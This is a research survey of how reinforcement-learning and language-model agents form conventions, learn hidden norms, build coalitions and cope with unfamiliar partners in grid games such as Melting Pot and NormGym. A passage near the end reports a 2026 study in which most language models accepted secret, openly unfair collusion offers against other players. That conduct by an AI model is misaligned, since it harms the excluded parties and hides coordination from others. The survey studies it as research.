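The classifier's input is a single image, so it can learn only rules whose violations are visible in one. To make violations easier to detect, the game gives each agent the colour it last planted. An agent that eats a berry may turn grey, the colour of a free rider, but this becomes less likely as one colour takes over the field. Before the designers reduced the chance of turning grey in this way, agents kept recolouring plants just to avoid being mistaken for free riders.

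In 20 training runs, Vinitsky and colleagues compared these agents with agents trained with the same algorithm but without the extra reward. With the extra reward, the leading colour covered more than half the field on average in the second half of an episode, and agents earned more even after subtracting the reward they lost from being zapped. They zapped about as often as the other agents, so the improvement must have come from using the beam differently. The extra reward also strengthened the incentive to conform, since free riders and planters of a rival colour became more likely to be zapped than planters of the leading colour.

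A field with half its berries in one colour and a quarter in each of the other two produces only 12.5 per cent more ripe berries than an even split, according to the ripening formula. But outcomes varied widely between runs, and a group that came close to a single colour would have gained far more.

Some groups settled on planting blue, which no agent preferred. If agents happen to plant blue early in training and punish free riders, their classifiers learn to label blue planters as approved, which reinforces the habit. An all-blue field is better for everyone than a mixed one, but an all-red field would double the reward of half the agents without reducing the others' reward. Vinitsky and colleagues consider this outcome realistic because human norms can also be arbitrary or harmful.

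Vinitsky and colleagues tested the parts of the design in a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution, where the group has to concentrate on clearing one of them. Agents that learned only from punishments they saw themselves did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as agents with access to all the records. When the classifier kept learning throughout training, returns rose quickly and then fell. They suggest that agents may have learned to punish cooperators that others had zapped by mistake, or forgotten how to recognise offences that had become rare.

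Stopping the classifier's learning fixed this problem, but it would probably handicap an agent that moved to another group, because the agent would keep judging others by its old group's rules. The study did not move agents between groups.

### Visitors in a berry field

Agapiou and colleagues test whether newcomers follow a convention. In one scenario, four focal agents that prefer red join twelve bots chosen for their tendency to plant green. In another, four focal agents with the same preference join twelve bots that tend to plant red. An observer needs both scenarios because an agent that plants red among red planters may be following the convention or its own preference. The table gives the planting expected from each kind of newcomer, inferred from the definitions.

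| Kind of visitor | Among green planters | Among red planters |
|---|---|---|
| Follower | Plants green | Plants red |
| Stubborn agent | Plants red | Plants red |
| Agent that always plants green | Plants green | Plants green |
| Free rider | Plants nothing | Plants nothing |

*ConventionPlay* (2026) formally describes the difference by treating each convention as a set of policies that work well together. An adaptive policy can belong to several sets. A follower belongs to both the green and the red set, while a stubborn agent belongs to only one.

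As in Clean Up, scores are a poor guide to whether visitors follow the convention, because a visitor that only eats may well earn more than one that helps the twelve bots plant. A better test is whether the visitors change colour after seeing what the bots are doing.

A third scenario puts fourteen focal agents with two bots that plant red or green. It tests whether residents can keep their own convention when visitors disregard it. Agapiou and colleagues say that the residents should punish bots that plant too much of the wrong colour.

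### When the convention keeps changing

*Bach or Stravinsky in the Matrix* removes the planting work and keeps only the disagreement. Players collect items that represent Bach or Stravinsky, and an encounter turns their inventories into mixed strategies, as in *Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix*. If both choose Bach, the Bach fan gets 3 and the Stravinsky fan gets 2. The rewards are reversed if both choose Stravinsky, and both players get nothing if they choose differently.

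Suppose each player holds four items of its chosen kind and one of the other. A Bach fan then gets 2.00 when both favour Bach, 1.40 when both favour Stravinsky and 0.80 when they differ. The Bach fan should pick Stravinsky if its partner always does, but stick with Bach if its partner copies the fan's previous choice, because that partner will switch to Bach. A capable agent therefore has to find out whether its partner will adapt.

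Some bots alternate between the two composers, switching after every encounter or after every three. The table shows a Bach fan's average reward per encounter, with the same inventories.

| What the Bach fan does | Partner switches every encounter | Partner switches every three encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses Bach | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Copies the partner's last choice | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| Switches in step with the partner | 1.70 | 1.70 |

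Copying what others just did works poorly when a convention changes, and if it switches at every encounter, copying does even worse than always making the same choice. The agent has to predict the next switch or watch which items its partner is collecting. These scenarios are therefore a stronger test of convention following than a fixed convention, which an agent might match because it already prefers that choice or by simple imitation.

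The eight-player version has similar tests, in which one Bach fan visits seven bots that always choose Bach, always choose Stravinsky or switch after every two encounters. Two of its other scenarios list seven focal players and three bots, which is two players too many, so anyone using them should check the actual numbers.

### Newcomers and unfamiliar rules

Some of the latest work tests whether language models can pick up an unfamiliar rule. In *Normative Modules* (2024), a newcomer joins a farming community with five crops, where chieftains announce which one to harvest. When there were several chieftains, an agent with an added module for learning norms generally followed the authoritative one more than an agent without the module did. The game gave no benefit for harvesting the same crop, and the agents read of one only in their instructions. The experiment therefore tests whether a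 newcomer recognises an authority more than whether it can discover a useful convention.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives newcomers no such announcement. A newcomer enters a grid-world café, shop or similar place with five to nine scripted agents and must complete an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community also has a hidden, arbitrary rule, such as queuing in a zigzag or using a particular door. Any agent that breaks the rule is marked with a red cross that everyone can see, and a newcomer that breaks it also loses reward.

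The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule. It then does new errands, during which it can't revise its belief about the rule. Li and colleagues designed these tests so that the shortest route always breaks the rule, so an agent can't comply just by acting in its own interest. The table shows how often newcomers finished the errand without breaking the rule.

| Newcomer | Familiar layout | New layout |
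|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best reinforcement-learning agent | 12.7% | 2.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score roughly doubled when it was given the rule, so its main difficulty was working out the rule. The reinforcement-learning agents trained separately on each rule, but for only a million steps, a thousandth of the training in Melting Pot's benchmark, so their low scores are weak evidence of what longer training could achieve. People reached 88 per cent, but this figure uses the best performance on each rule, so it mainly shows that the task is possible.

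Li and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded just by imitating the other agents. They took eight rules that the model had followed perfectly and gave all the scripted agents an extra habit that nobody punished. The model still had a perfect score on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the rule. This is good evidence that it had understood those rules, but the test covers only rules it had already followed perfectly.

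The models learned mostly from their own punishments. Their beliefs improved less after they saw others punished, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw others break this rule 173 times without punishment, but revised this belief only after it received a penalty itself. Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier, by contrast, learns from every time an agent could have fired but did not.

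Training on similar rules helped a little. A small model trained both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions improved its score from 0 to 13.7 per cent on rules it had not seen. But it still barely revised its beliefs after observing what others did.

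## Do agents form coalitions?

Agents have acted as coalitions in several kinds of game, but designers have usually supplied part of what held them together, such as a contract, a shared reward or a recognition signal. Coalition formation is the least studied of the behaviours designers expect from mixed-motive grid games. Most experiments on how alliances begin use matrix games or other settings without a grid.

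### How to recognise a coalition

Two agents form a coalition only if they treat each other differently from outsiders in the same circumstances and also earn more together than apart. Harvesting side by side or never firing at each other is not enough to show this, since the agents may have learned separately to visit the same patch, or may never fire at anyone. An experimenter can measure what they earn apart by replacing one of them with an equally skilled stranger. The figures in this table are invented.

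| Pair | Hits per 100 encounters with each other | Hits per 100 encounters with others | Return each, together | Return each, apart | Coalition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful neighbours | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | No, they treat everyone alike |
| Efficient workmates | 30 | 30 | 55 | 40 | No, they treat everyone alike |
| Agents that favour their own colour | 5 | 30 | 40 | 45 | No, they gain nothing from it |
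| Allies | 5 | 30 | 55 | 40 | Yes |

*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) looks for coalitions by measuring how much information agents' internal states share. Its twelve agents trained in three groups of four, and each earned more when its group chose the same action. After 10,000 of 25,000 episodes, two agents swapped groups. The swap is a good test of the method because the experimenter knows which group each agent belongs to. But the rewards created the groups, so the experiment can't show that agents would form them on their own. The internal states of agents with similar habits might also share a lot of information even if the agents aren't allies.

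Some researchers use the word "coalition" more loosely. In *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an army in the video game StarCraft splits into "coalitions" to attack a common enemy. All the army's units are on the same side, so these subgroups show division of labour.

### Two guards for one orchard

*Commons Harvest: Partnership* is the Melting Pot map that most directly calls for a coalition. Two agents start inside an area of apples with two entrances, and anyone coming in has to pass a narrow point where a guard can easily hit them with a beam. Agents removed by it always return outside the area. Each partner has to guard one entrance, pick apples sparingly and rely on the other to do the same.

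An agent that betrays its partner must then guard both entrances alone, which makes betrayal less tempting. Suppose the orchard will yield 100 more apples if it stays protected, so that two partners get 50 each. An agent that shoots its partner could have all 100. But if it gets nothing once outsiders break in, betrayal gives it more apples on average only if it can keep them out more than half the time. Agapiou and colleagues accordingly describe the trust between partners as a product of mutual self-interest.

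They wrote five scenarios for the map:

| Scenario | Focal agents | Bots | What the bots do | Focal agent's partner inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | Guard an entrance, pick sparingly and keep to their own side | A bot |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | The same | Another focal agent |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | Pick sparingly but fire much more readily | A bot |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | The same as in scenario 2 | Another focal agent |
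| 4 | 2 | 5 | Never fire, and strip the apples if they get in | Another focal agent |

Scenarios 0 and 2 are the harder tests of partnership because the focal agent has never met its partner. The bots in scenario 0 keep to their own side because during training they lost reward for crossing the middle, so the designers built in that part of the partnership.

An agent could score well without recognising its partner, by shooting whoever comes through its entrance and never crossing the middle. To check whether it does recognise its partner, an experimenter could move the partner outside and let it try to return. An agent that lets its partner in but shoots strangers is treating the partner as an ally, while one that shoots its partner is guarding a place. SocialJax, a newer collection of games by Guo and colleagues, includes the map, so researchers could run this check there.

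Another Melting Pot game, *Coop Mining*, tests whether an agent can find a partner. Any agent can mine iron alone for a reward of 1. Gold gives two miners a reward of 8 each, but only if exactly two work on it within three steps. In one scenario, a focal agent joins four bots that mine only iron and one that tries to mine gold. The focal agent can identify the gold miner by its failed attempts and then stay close to it. Their partnership does little harm to the others, although a third miner would prevent the pair from collecting the gold.

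### Alliances and contracts outside grid games

*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) explains why independent learners have trouble forming alliances. Its games have no map. The total reward is fixed, so two players can both gain only at a third player's expense.

In one of these games, three players each choose heads or tails. If all choose the same, each gets 1/3. Otherwise the odd one out gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each. Suppose one player always chooses heads and the other two are learners. The learners could both choose tails and get 1/2 each, but a learner that chooses tails alone gets nothing. Choosing heads earns a learner at least as much as tails whatever the other learner does, and both end up choosing it. Hughes and colleagues call this an alliance dilemma, a social dilemma between two players that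 arises from the fixed behaviour of the rest. Of 1,000 random three-player games, 54 per cent contained one.

They then trained agents on a longer game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips and on every turn gives one to another player or discards it. The players with the most chips at the end share a reward of 1. If everyone discards, all three tie and get 1/3 each. Two players that exchange chips get 1/2 each, but either could do better by accepting chips and giving none back. Independent learners soon discarded everything. When the researchers replaced one learner with a bot that copied another learner's moves, the copied learner began giving the bot chips. A selfish learner could cooperate if its partner already reciprocated, as with Lerer and Peysakhovich's tit-for-tat agent.

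Hughes and colleagues added contracts to help learners form alliances by themselves. On every turn, each player could name a partner and propose an action for both of them. If two proposals matched, the game forced both players to comply. Two agents with this option regularly beat a third without it. When all three had it, they competed for contracts, and those that signed more tended to collect more chips.

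In a looser version, a player had six steps to keep its promise and lost 1 point if it didn't. Early in training, agents act almost at random and break most promises, so they would learn never to sign. To prevent this, the designers made them propose a randomly chosen contract at least half the time. The agents first signed agreements not to give chips, then discovered the value of exchanging them and formed two-player alliances. They chose their own allies, but the game enforced the agreements. Hughes and colleagues suggest trying contracts in grid worlds, where they expect agreements about single actions to be too detailed to be useful.

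Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, obtained teams without contracts by changing the rewards during training. In each episode, the method divided agents into random groups whose members shared some of their reward. Agents received only noisy information about who shared with whom, so they had to judge partly from behaviour who was on their side. Baker then tested the agents with each earning only its own reward.

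In one five-player game, each player picks a "buddy" or sits out. Two players that pick each other get 2 each. A player whose choice is not returned loses 2, and the player it picked gains 1. Selfish learners formed no pairs and earned nothing. Agents trained with random sharing formed pairs that often lasted most of the episode, although a member could gain by leaving for someone else.

The other test was a simulated physical world with enough food for two of its three agents. Agents could attack one another, and those that died came back later at the edge of the area. Among selfish agents, deaths were spread fairly evenly. After training with shared rewards, up to 90 per cent of deaths were of a single agent, which suggests that the other two had joined forces against it. Coming back at the edge might also make an agent more likely to die again, but the selfish agents faced the same rule.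 A count of who attacked whom would be stronger evidence. The teams also controlled the food less reliably than agents that Baker trained as a fixed pair.

### Choosing whom to play with

Agents can also seek out cooperators without forming a lasting alliance. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), selfish learners chose partners for a prisoner's dilemma that had no map. Each agent could see every other agent's action in its last game, and a chosen agent could not refuse to play.

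The agents first learned to pick cooperators to exploit them. They then learned to retaliate against exploiters, which made cooperation more rewarding. After about 10,000 episodes, around 90 per cent of chosen partners had cooperated in their previous game, and most agents later played something close to tit-for-tat. Agents paired at random learned to defect instead. Since the agents earned only the game's rewards, this is good evidence that selfish learners can come to prefer cooperators. But they were responding to a partner's record, and would have chosen a stranger with the same record just as readily.

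Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, worked out mathematically when partner selection encourages cooperation. In their game, a partner's cooperation is worth b to a player, and defecting always gives the player an extra c. Under a rule called "out-for-tat", two players stay together only if both cooperate, and otherwise the player that is learning draws a new partner. Over two rounds, learning favours cooperation when

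b × V > 2c,

where V is the variance in how often members of the population cooperate. If everyone cooperates half the time, V is 0 and learning favours defection, because a new partner is no better than the old one. If half cooperate 95 per cent of the time and half 5 per cent, V is about 0.20, and cooperation gains ground if b is at least 10 times c. V can't exceed 1/4, so b always has to be more than 8 times c in two-round games, although the paper puts the minimum at 4. Longer games relax the requirement.

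The reverse rule, under which players stay together only if both defect, works equally well over two rounds because it keeps defectors paired with one another. If players always stay or always switch, the whole population ends up defecting. The rule for leaving a partner is fixed here, whereas the agents of Anastassacos and colleagues learned their own partner preferences. In *Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena*, agents would also have to find a preferred partner on the map and reach it before another agent did.

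### Signals between teammates

The clearest coalitions on a grid come from the 2023 Melting Pot contest, which scored each team only on its own agents' returns. Several teams gave their agents ways to recognise teammates, and Trivedi and colleagues include the teams' descriptions of these methods.

In Clean Up, the agents of the winning team, Marlshmallows, walked to the west wall and lined up side by side. At step 35, the two closest to the water became cleaners and the others in the line became full-time eaters. One cleaner could leave for the orchard when it saw two other players in the water, and the other could leave when it saw three. Another team, monkey_king, used a similar line-up and assigned jobs according to how many teammates arrived. When two arrived, one ate and the other cleaned only when needed.

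The two teams' rules explain how agents could get a reciprocating bot to clean and then spend all their own time eating. Some teammates cleaned long enough to get the bot to start cleaning, and the rest knew from the line-up that they could leave the cleaning to others. Trivedi and colleagues point out that this outcome isn't necessarily antisocial, since the river can stay clean and everyone may eat.

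In Territory, Marlshmallows' agents began by turning and firing the wall-claiming beam in a fixed sequence. They treated any neighbour that didn't do the same as a bot. Teammates that met later also fired this beam as a greeting. Each agent had only eight others to greet, so one that fired it more than eight times had to be a bot. Another team, rookie, had its agents begin by painting only the middle of each of their four walls.

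Such a signal works only while outsiders don't know it. A bot that copied the opening moves would pass for a teammate, and an agent's own side might not recognise it if it missed the meeting.

In the recording where two focal agents remove the only bot near them and then share the land, the pair meets the first condition for a coalition because they attacked the outsider and spared each other. They probably meet the second too. If three rooms have 30 walls each, two agents that eliminate the third can hold up to 45 walls each instead of 30. The total can't rise above 90, so the pair's whole gain comes from the agent they eliminated, whereas the contest's organisers wanted agents to pursue their goals in ways that also benefit the wider group.

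All the recognition signals in the teams' descriptions are rules that people wrote, although Trivedi and colleagues write that agents "learned" this kind of coordination. Even rookie, which used reinforcement learning, relied on a scripted opening. MeltingTeam, which also used reinforcement learning, wanted its agents to cooperate with teammates and defect against bots in the Prisoner's Dilemma game. It couldn't get its agents to distinguish teammates from bots using their observations, so it trained them to cooperate with everyone. Agents that train only with their own population have little reason to develop a signal, since everyone they meet is a teammate.

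### Recent work on factions and collusion

In recent studies with language models, researchers also tend to supply the alliance themselves. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered one of four players in a text version of Clean Up a secret partnership with another player. If both accepted, they received either a private message channel or private strategic hints. Equality of rewards was 0.937 without an alliance, 0.670 with the channel and 0.786 with the hints. It would be 0.5 if two of the four players took everything and split it evenly. The channel opened at game 5 of 20 and the hints began at game 10, so equality may have been lower with the channel partly because that alliance lasted longer.

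Once the alliance began, the players outside it almost stopped cleaning and zapping, while its members kept earning. The models chose whether to join and with whom, but the researchers created the opportunity. Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98 per cent of offers that openly described the tools as secret and unfair. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused all of these offers but accepted between 49 and 100 per cent of those with neutral wording.

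*Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) places six language-model agents on a shared 8-by-8 grid, where they can gather resources, give, steal and attack. It divides them into two hidden factions of three, so agents may discover their allies but do not choose them.

Agents can also favour their own group without forming a coalition. *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism* (2019) gave agents meaningless group tags in a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that favouritism can arise when agents learn from personal experience but see outsiders as all alike, even when favouring their own group doesn't benefit them. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) found that language models' preference for a bare group label largely disappeared once giving left them with less. The remaining preference depended on how they had seen their group behave. When they could keep track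 of individuals, they preferred a generous outsider to a stingy member of their own group.

There is still little evidence that self-interested learners on a grid will choose allies, recognise them later and stay loyal when betrayal would earn more reward. Researchers could study this on the existing *Commons Harvest: Partnership* map by training agents on their own rewards, then swapping partners and outsiders to see whether each agent stays loyal to its former partner or to whoever is inside the orchard.

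## Do the learned behaviours survive contact with strangers?

Learned behaviours usually carry over to strangers only in part. Agents that cooperate with their training partners tend to do worse with unfamiliar ones. In the 2023 Melting Pot contest, the agents that earned the most among strangers often left those strangers with little. Much of the evidence comes from Melting Pot's test scores, which can make agents look more cooperative than they are.

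### How agents come to depend on their training partners

Agents that learn together adjust to one another's habits, however arbitrary, and get no practice with anyone else's. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) measured the cost. Its experimenters trained several pairs of agents separately under identical conditions, then matched the first agent of one pair with the second agent of another. If D is the average return of the original pairs and O that of the mixed pairs, the share lost is

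(D − O) / D.

In Laser Tag, a grid game in which two agents fire beams at each other, agents on one small map earned an average reward of 30.44 when playing with the agent they had trained with, but 20.03 when paired with one from a separate training run, a loss of 34 per cent. On another map the loss was 72 per cent. Gathering showed no such loss, presumably because its players don't need to coordinate. Training each new policy against a mixture of earlier ones reduced the loss on the first Laser Tag map to 5.5 per cent.

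Fixed roles create another kind of dependence. When Agapiou and colleagues trained agents on Clean Up, the same seven agents met in every episode. In the tests, the software fills each focal slot by drawing one of the seven at random, and it can draw the same agent twice. Suppose two of the seven always clean and five always eat. In the scenario with four focal agents and three free-riding bots, the chance of drawing fewer than two cleaners is

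(5/7)⁴ + 4 × (2/7) × (5/7)³ ≈ 0.68.

Apples grow fastest when two players clean at once. A group that always had two players cleaning in training would fail to do this in about two out of three tests.

### What a score between 0 and 1 means

Raw returns differ so much between games that averaging them would make little sense. For each scenario, Agapiou and colleagues rescale the focal agents' average return F to

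(F − F_worst) / (F_best − F_worst),

where F_worst and F_best are the lowest and highest average returns among all the agents they tried. The low end usually comes from an agent that picks actions at random. The high end usually comes from an "exploiter", a self-interested agent that trains for a billion steps on the test scenario itself, bots included.

The exploiter also did no better than the random agent in eleven scenarios, including the one with three free riders in Clean Up, and Agapiou and colleagues had no better exploiter to replace it. In those scenarios, the best ordinary agent scores 1, however badly it plays. In one scenario of a cooking game, the random agent beat all the others because the trained agents got in the way of competent bots and it didn't.

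Coins distorts the other end of the scale. Suppose two greedy players each take 100 coins, half of each colour. Each gains 1 for every coin it takes and loses 2 for every coin of its own colour that the other takes, so each ends with 100 − 100 = 0. A player that collects nothing beside the same greedy partner ends with −100, while two players that took only their own colour could have had 100 each. If nobody in the comparison cooperates, the greedy player's return of 0 is the best available and gets a score of 1. If the comparison includes a cooperating pair, the same return gets a score of 0.5. This is how every trained agent in Coins scored well without learning to cooperate.

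Scores can also exceed 1, because the exploiters are self-interested and can fail to cooperate when several of them face a dilemma together. Duque and colleagues' agents, for example, scored 1.63 in Commons Harvest. Anyone comparing methods should also look at the raw returns, preferably beside those of a group known to cooperate.

### The 2022 baselines

Agapiou and colleagues used this scale to test three learning architectures, with three training runs per game and a billion steps per agent. ACB, short for actor-critic baseline, predicts its own return and makes an action more likely if the result beats the prediction. V-MPO uses the same network with a different learning rule. OPRE, designed for multiplayer games, switches between 16 learned options and uses co-players' observations during training. They also tested prosocial versions, which learned from the group's average reward.

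ACB scored highest on average, followed by V-MPO and OPRE, but it had ranked last of the three in the first Melting Pot paper. Agapiou and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to reward rescaling during training, which ACB had previously lacked. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which agents have better social skills.

Self-interested agents did better on average than prosocial ones. Prosocial agents share a reward, which makes it hard for each agent to tell which of its actions produced the reward and lets it do nothing while others produce it. But in Clean Up, only prosocial agents scored significantly above random play. They also did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt games and on two of the Commons Harvest maps. All the architectures scored close to random play in the cooking games, a rock-paper-scissors game and a capture-the-flag game.

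Agapiou and colleagues infer that to do well across the whole collection, an agent would have to balance self-interest and prosociality to suit the situation. They did little tuning and offer the scores as a rough indication of what standard methods achieve. The Clean Up result also does not show that the prosocial agents responded to the bots at all, since agents that clean some of the time regardless of what the bots do could have produced it.

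### The 2023 contest

More than 100 teams entered the contest, which Trivedi and colleagues ran in three phases. Each team had to supply agents for all four games, and a score above 1 meant beating the best of the 2022 baselines.

| Phase | Scenarios | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 held-out ones | 23 | 8 |
| Final | All 51 held-out ones | 23 | 8 |

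The final was a weaker test of how agents handle strangers than the term "held-out" implies. During development, teams could study the bots' code. In the practice phase, they could see their scores on the 12 held-out scenarios and revise their agents for ten days. Each team then chose up to three of its earlier entries for the final, and the best one counted. Nearly a quarter of the final scenarios could therefore have influenced the entries. The rest contained new bots of familiar kinds, such as reciprocators and convention followers, in different numbers and mixtures.

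The winning team, Marlshmallows, refined its hand-written rules by watching the results. In the Prisoner's Dilemma game, its agents collected red items, which stand for defection, and took green ones only when they saw no red. In Allelopathic Harvest, they ate the nearest ripe berry, replanted in red when nothing was ripe, and fired at any green player within range. The team also entered a version that favoured green. Neither version tried to detect which colour the other players had settled on.

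Trivedi and colleagues think trained agents would have had a better chance if the rules of the games had been harder to understand. Several of the other entries that beat the baselines did use reinforcement learning, some with rewards their teams tailored to each game.

The bots' returns suffered most when they played alongside the hand-written entries. The top two teams also did very well in some games and very badly in others, which an average can easily hide. For example, a team that scores 2.4, 1.6, 0.4 and 0.2 averages 1.15 and beats a team that scores 1.1 in every game.

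### Capability profiles

To find out where each entry was strong, Trivedi and colleagues estimated eight abilities for each of eight entries. Four were abilities in the individual games. The others were playing as residents, playing as visitors, defending oneself and being flexible. The model compares each ability a with the scenario's demand d for it and predicts, apart from noise,

score = σ(a₁ − d₁) × σ(a₂ − d₂) × … × σ(a₈ − d₈),

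where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An ability equal to the demand contributes a factor of 0.5, and one that exceeds it by 2 contributes 0.88. Because the factors multiply, a serious weakness drags the prediction down whatever the other abilities are.

The winner's profile was strong in visiting, defence and flexibility, but its ability in the Prisoner's Dilemma game was the worst of the eight. A low-ranked team had the highest ability in Allelopathic Harvest.

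Trivedi and colleagues then hid a tenth of the results and tried to predict them in three ways. The simplest was to always predict an entry's average score. The most accurate was XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees and is hard to interpret.

| Method | Average squared error | Typical error, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The entry's average score | 0.042 | 0.20 |
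| Capability profile | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| XGBoost | 0.012 | 0.11 |

The profiles thus contain real information, but the test was small. Each entry had 51 results, and Trivedi and colleagues ran three trials, each hiding only about five results per entry. For two of the eight entries, the profile predicted no better than the average did. (For one of these, the printed error for the average is 0.120, which must be a misprint for 0.012, since only the smaller number gives the overall figure of 0.042.) XGBoost also learned from all eight entries together, while each profile used the results of one, which may account for some of XGBoost's lead.

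A high "flexibility" value means an entry scored well in scenarios the organisers had labelled as needing flexibility. An entry with fixed rules that happened to suit those scenarios would get the same value.

### Should the bots' returns count?

The organisers drew three lessons. First, they had assumed that learning agents would not exploit the difference between focal agents and bots, but had not considered that people might write rules to exploit it. Second, ranking teams game by game would have prevented anyone from winning by doing well in only a few games, and more varied final scenarios would also have helped. Third, the scoring should include several measures of welfare, so that antisocial play would lower a team's score. They planned to run the next contest with language-model agents in a different simulator, Concordia. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents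 in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) uses that simulator to study the same problem of generalisation.

The contest defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but it ranked teams only by their own agents' scores. Suppose three focal agents join four bots. Team A's agents earn 100 each and leave the bots with 20 each, a total of 380. Team B's agents earn 90 each and so do the bots, a total of 630. Team A ranks higher. The organisers had chosen scenarios in which agents could do well for themselves and others at once, but the highest-scoring agents did not necessarily do both.

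Agapiou and colleagues defend the focal return as a clear measure that works in every game. The total return of all players is always zero in a zero-sum game, so it can't measure performance there. The bots' returns can also mislead. If peaceful residents of Territory hold off an aggressor, the aggressor's return falls, but that should not count against the residents. The altruists in Clean Up rarely eat, so they earn little whoever visits.

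But the bots stand in for the people such agents might one day affect, so Agapiou and colleagues suggest reporting the bots' average return, and how unequal their returns are, as secondary measures. This seems the better solution because separate figures show what happened to each side, whereas a single combined score would again let a team make up for harming the bots by earning more itself.

### SocialJax: faster training without strangers

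SocialJax, which Guo and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, makes such experiments much faster. Training for a billion steps in Coins takes less than 3 hours on one GPU, compared with about 150 hours for Melting Pot with RLlib, a common training library.

Guo and colleagues used this speed to vary how much agents shared their rewards. The table shows the group's mean return when each agent gave a co-player's reward no weight, half the weight of its own, or equal weight.

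| Game | Nothing | Half | The same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 162 | 164 |
| Commons Harvest, open map | 67 | 283 | 420 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,780 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 741 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 299 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 260 | 227 |

In Gift Refinement, tokens triple when one agent gives them to another, so everyone gains if agents trust one another to give. That game and the open orchard needed full reward sharing. Agents in Clean Up did best with half sharing, which still gave them a clear signal of what their own actions had earned. At that setting, each of seven agents keeps a quarter of its own reward, close to the level that Willis and colleagues had estimated for Clean Up by a different method.

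All these returns come from agents playing with their training partners. SocialJax has no held-out bots, so the returns don't show how the agents would treat strangers. The nearest test is in Guo and colleagues' Schelling diagrams, which used groups that mixed agents trained on a shared reward with agents trained selfishly. On the open map of Commons Harvest, a single selfish agent severely reduced everyone else's returns by taking the last apples in each patch. The cooperators mostly responded by picking even less. On the map with two closed rooms, the walls protected the cooperators better than anything they had learned. It took more than one selfish agent to do serious damage there, because a lone one that had emptied the first room still had to find its way into the second.

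### Newer work on unfamiliar partners

Most methods for preparing agents to meet strangers come from ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent has to work with unfamiliar teammates without practising with them first. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) notes that this field covers only teams whose members' goals never conflict. An agent in such a team may misread its partner, but the partner has no incentive to exploit it.

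One approach is to train against the hardest mixture of partners. In the method of Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, the agent's policy π and the mixture of training scenarios β change together, with the aim

max over π, min over β, of U(π, β),

where U is the focal agents' average return. The agent improves on the current mixture while the mixture shifts towards partners with whom it does badly. A weakness of this aim is that some partners are hopeless. Suppose an agent earns 10 with partner A, where 10 is the most anyone could earn, and 60 with partner B, where 100 is possible. The rule above concentrates on A, although there is nothing left to learn. Villin and colleagues also offer a version that minimises regret, the gap between what the agent earns and what it could have earned. The regret is 0 with A and 40 with B, so training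 moves to B.

The training partners learned in separate groups and differed in how much they cared about others' rewards and about avoiding losses. The method was tested with both familiar and unfamiliar teammates, in games that included Melting Pot's cooking game. It was more robust than training an agent with copies of itself or with an even mixture of partners.

In games where agents see only part of the map, a partner that moves out of view is harder to predict. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, trained agents to estimate where a hidden partner is and what it will do next. They tested the agents with 12 unfamiliar partners in a cooking game with a shared reward. On the most open of the four layouts, the agents scored 249 and the next best method scored 165.5, but on one other layout the difference was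 well within the margin of error.

Even partners with a shared reward can learn to free ride. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) reports this in Tag, where two chasers both gain a point when either catches a runner. Ordinary learners often left the chasing to their partner and did much worse with an unfamiliar partner or runner. Agents trained to be averse to the risk of a partner letting them down earned slightly less reward in training but held up better with unfamiliar partners and runners, including partners that free rode.

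*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest recent test with mixed motives. A single learner trained with a growing pool of stored policies, then played with unfamiliar co-players in one test scenario from each of six Melting Pot games. During play, the method adjusted part of the learner's network using a memory of how other agents had acted in similar situations.

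In Clean Up, the learner earned an average reward of 233 over four training runs, against 152 for the best earlier method in the comparison. It also led in the Prisoner's Dilemma game, by 12.3 to 9.8, and in Stag Hunt, but the Stag Hunt margin was too small to mean much. Without the pool of stored policies, its reward fell from 14.6 to 7.9 in Stag Hunt and from 12.3 to 10.2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma game. In Weis and colleagues' matrix game, agents trained without a variety of partners ended up defecting.

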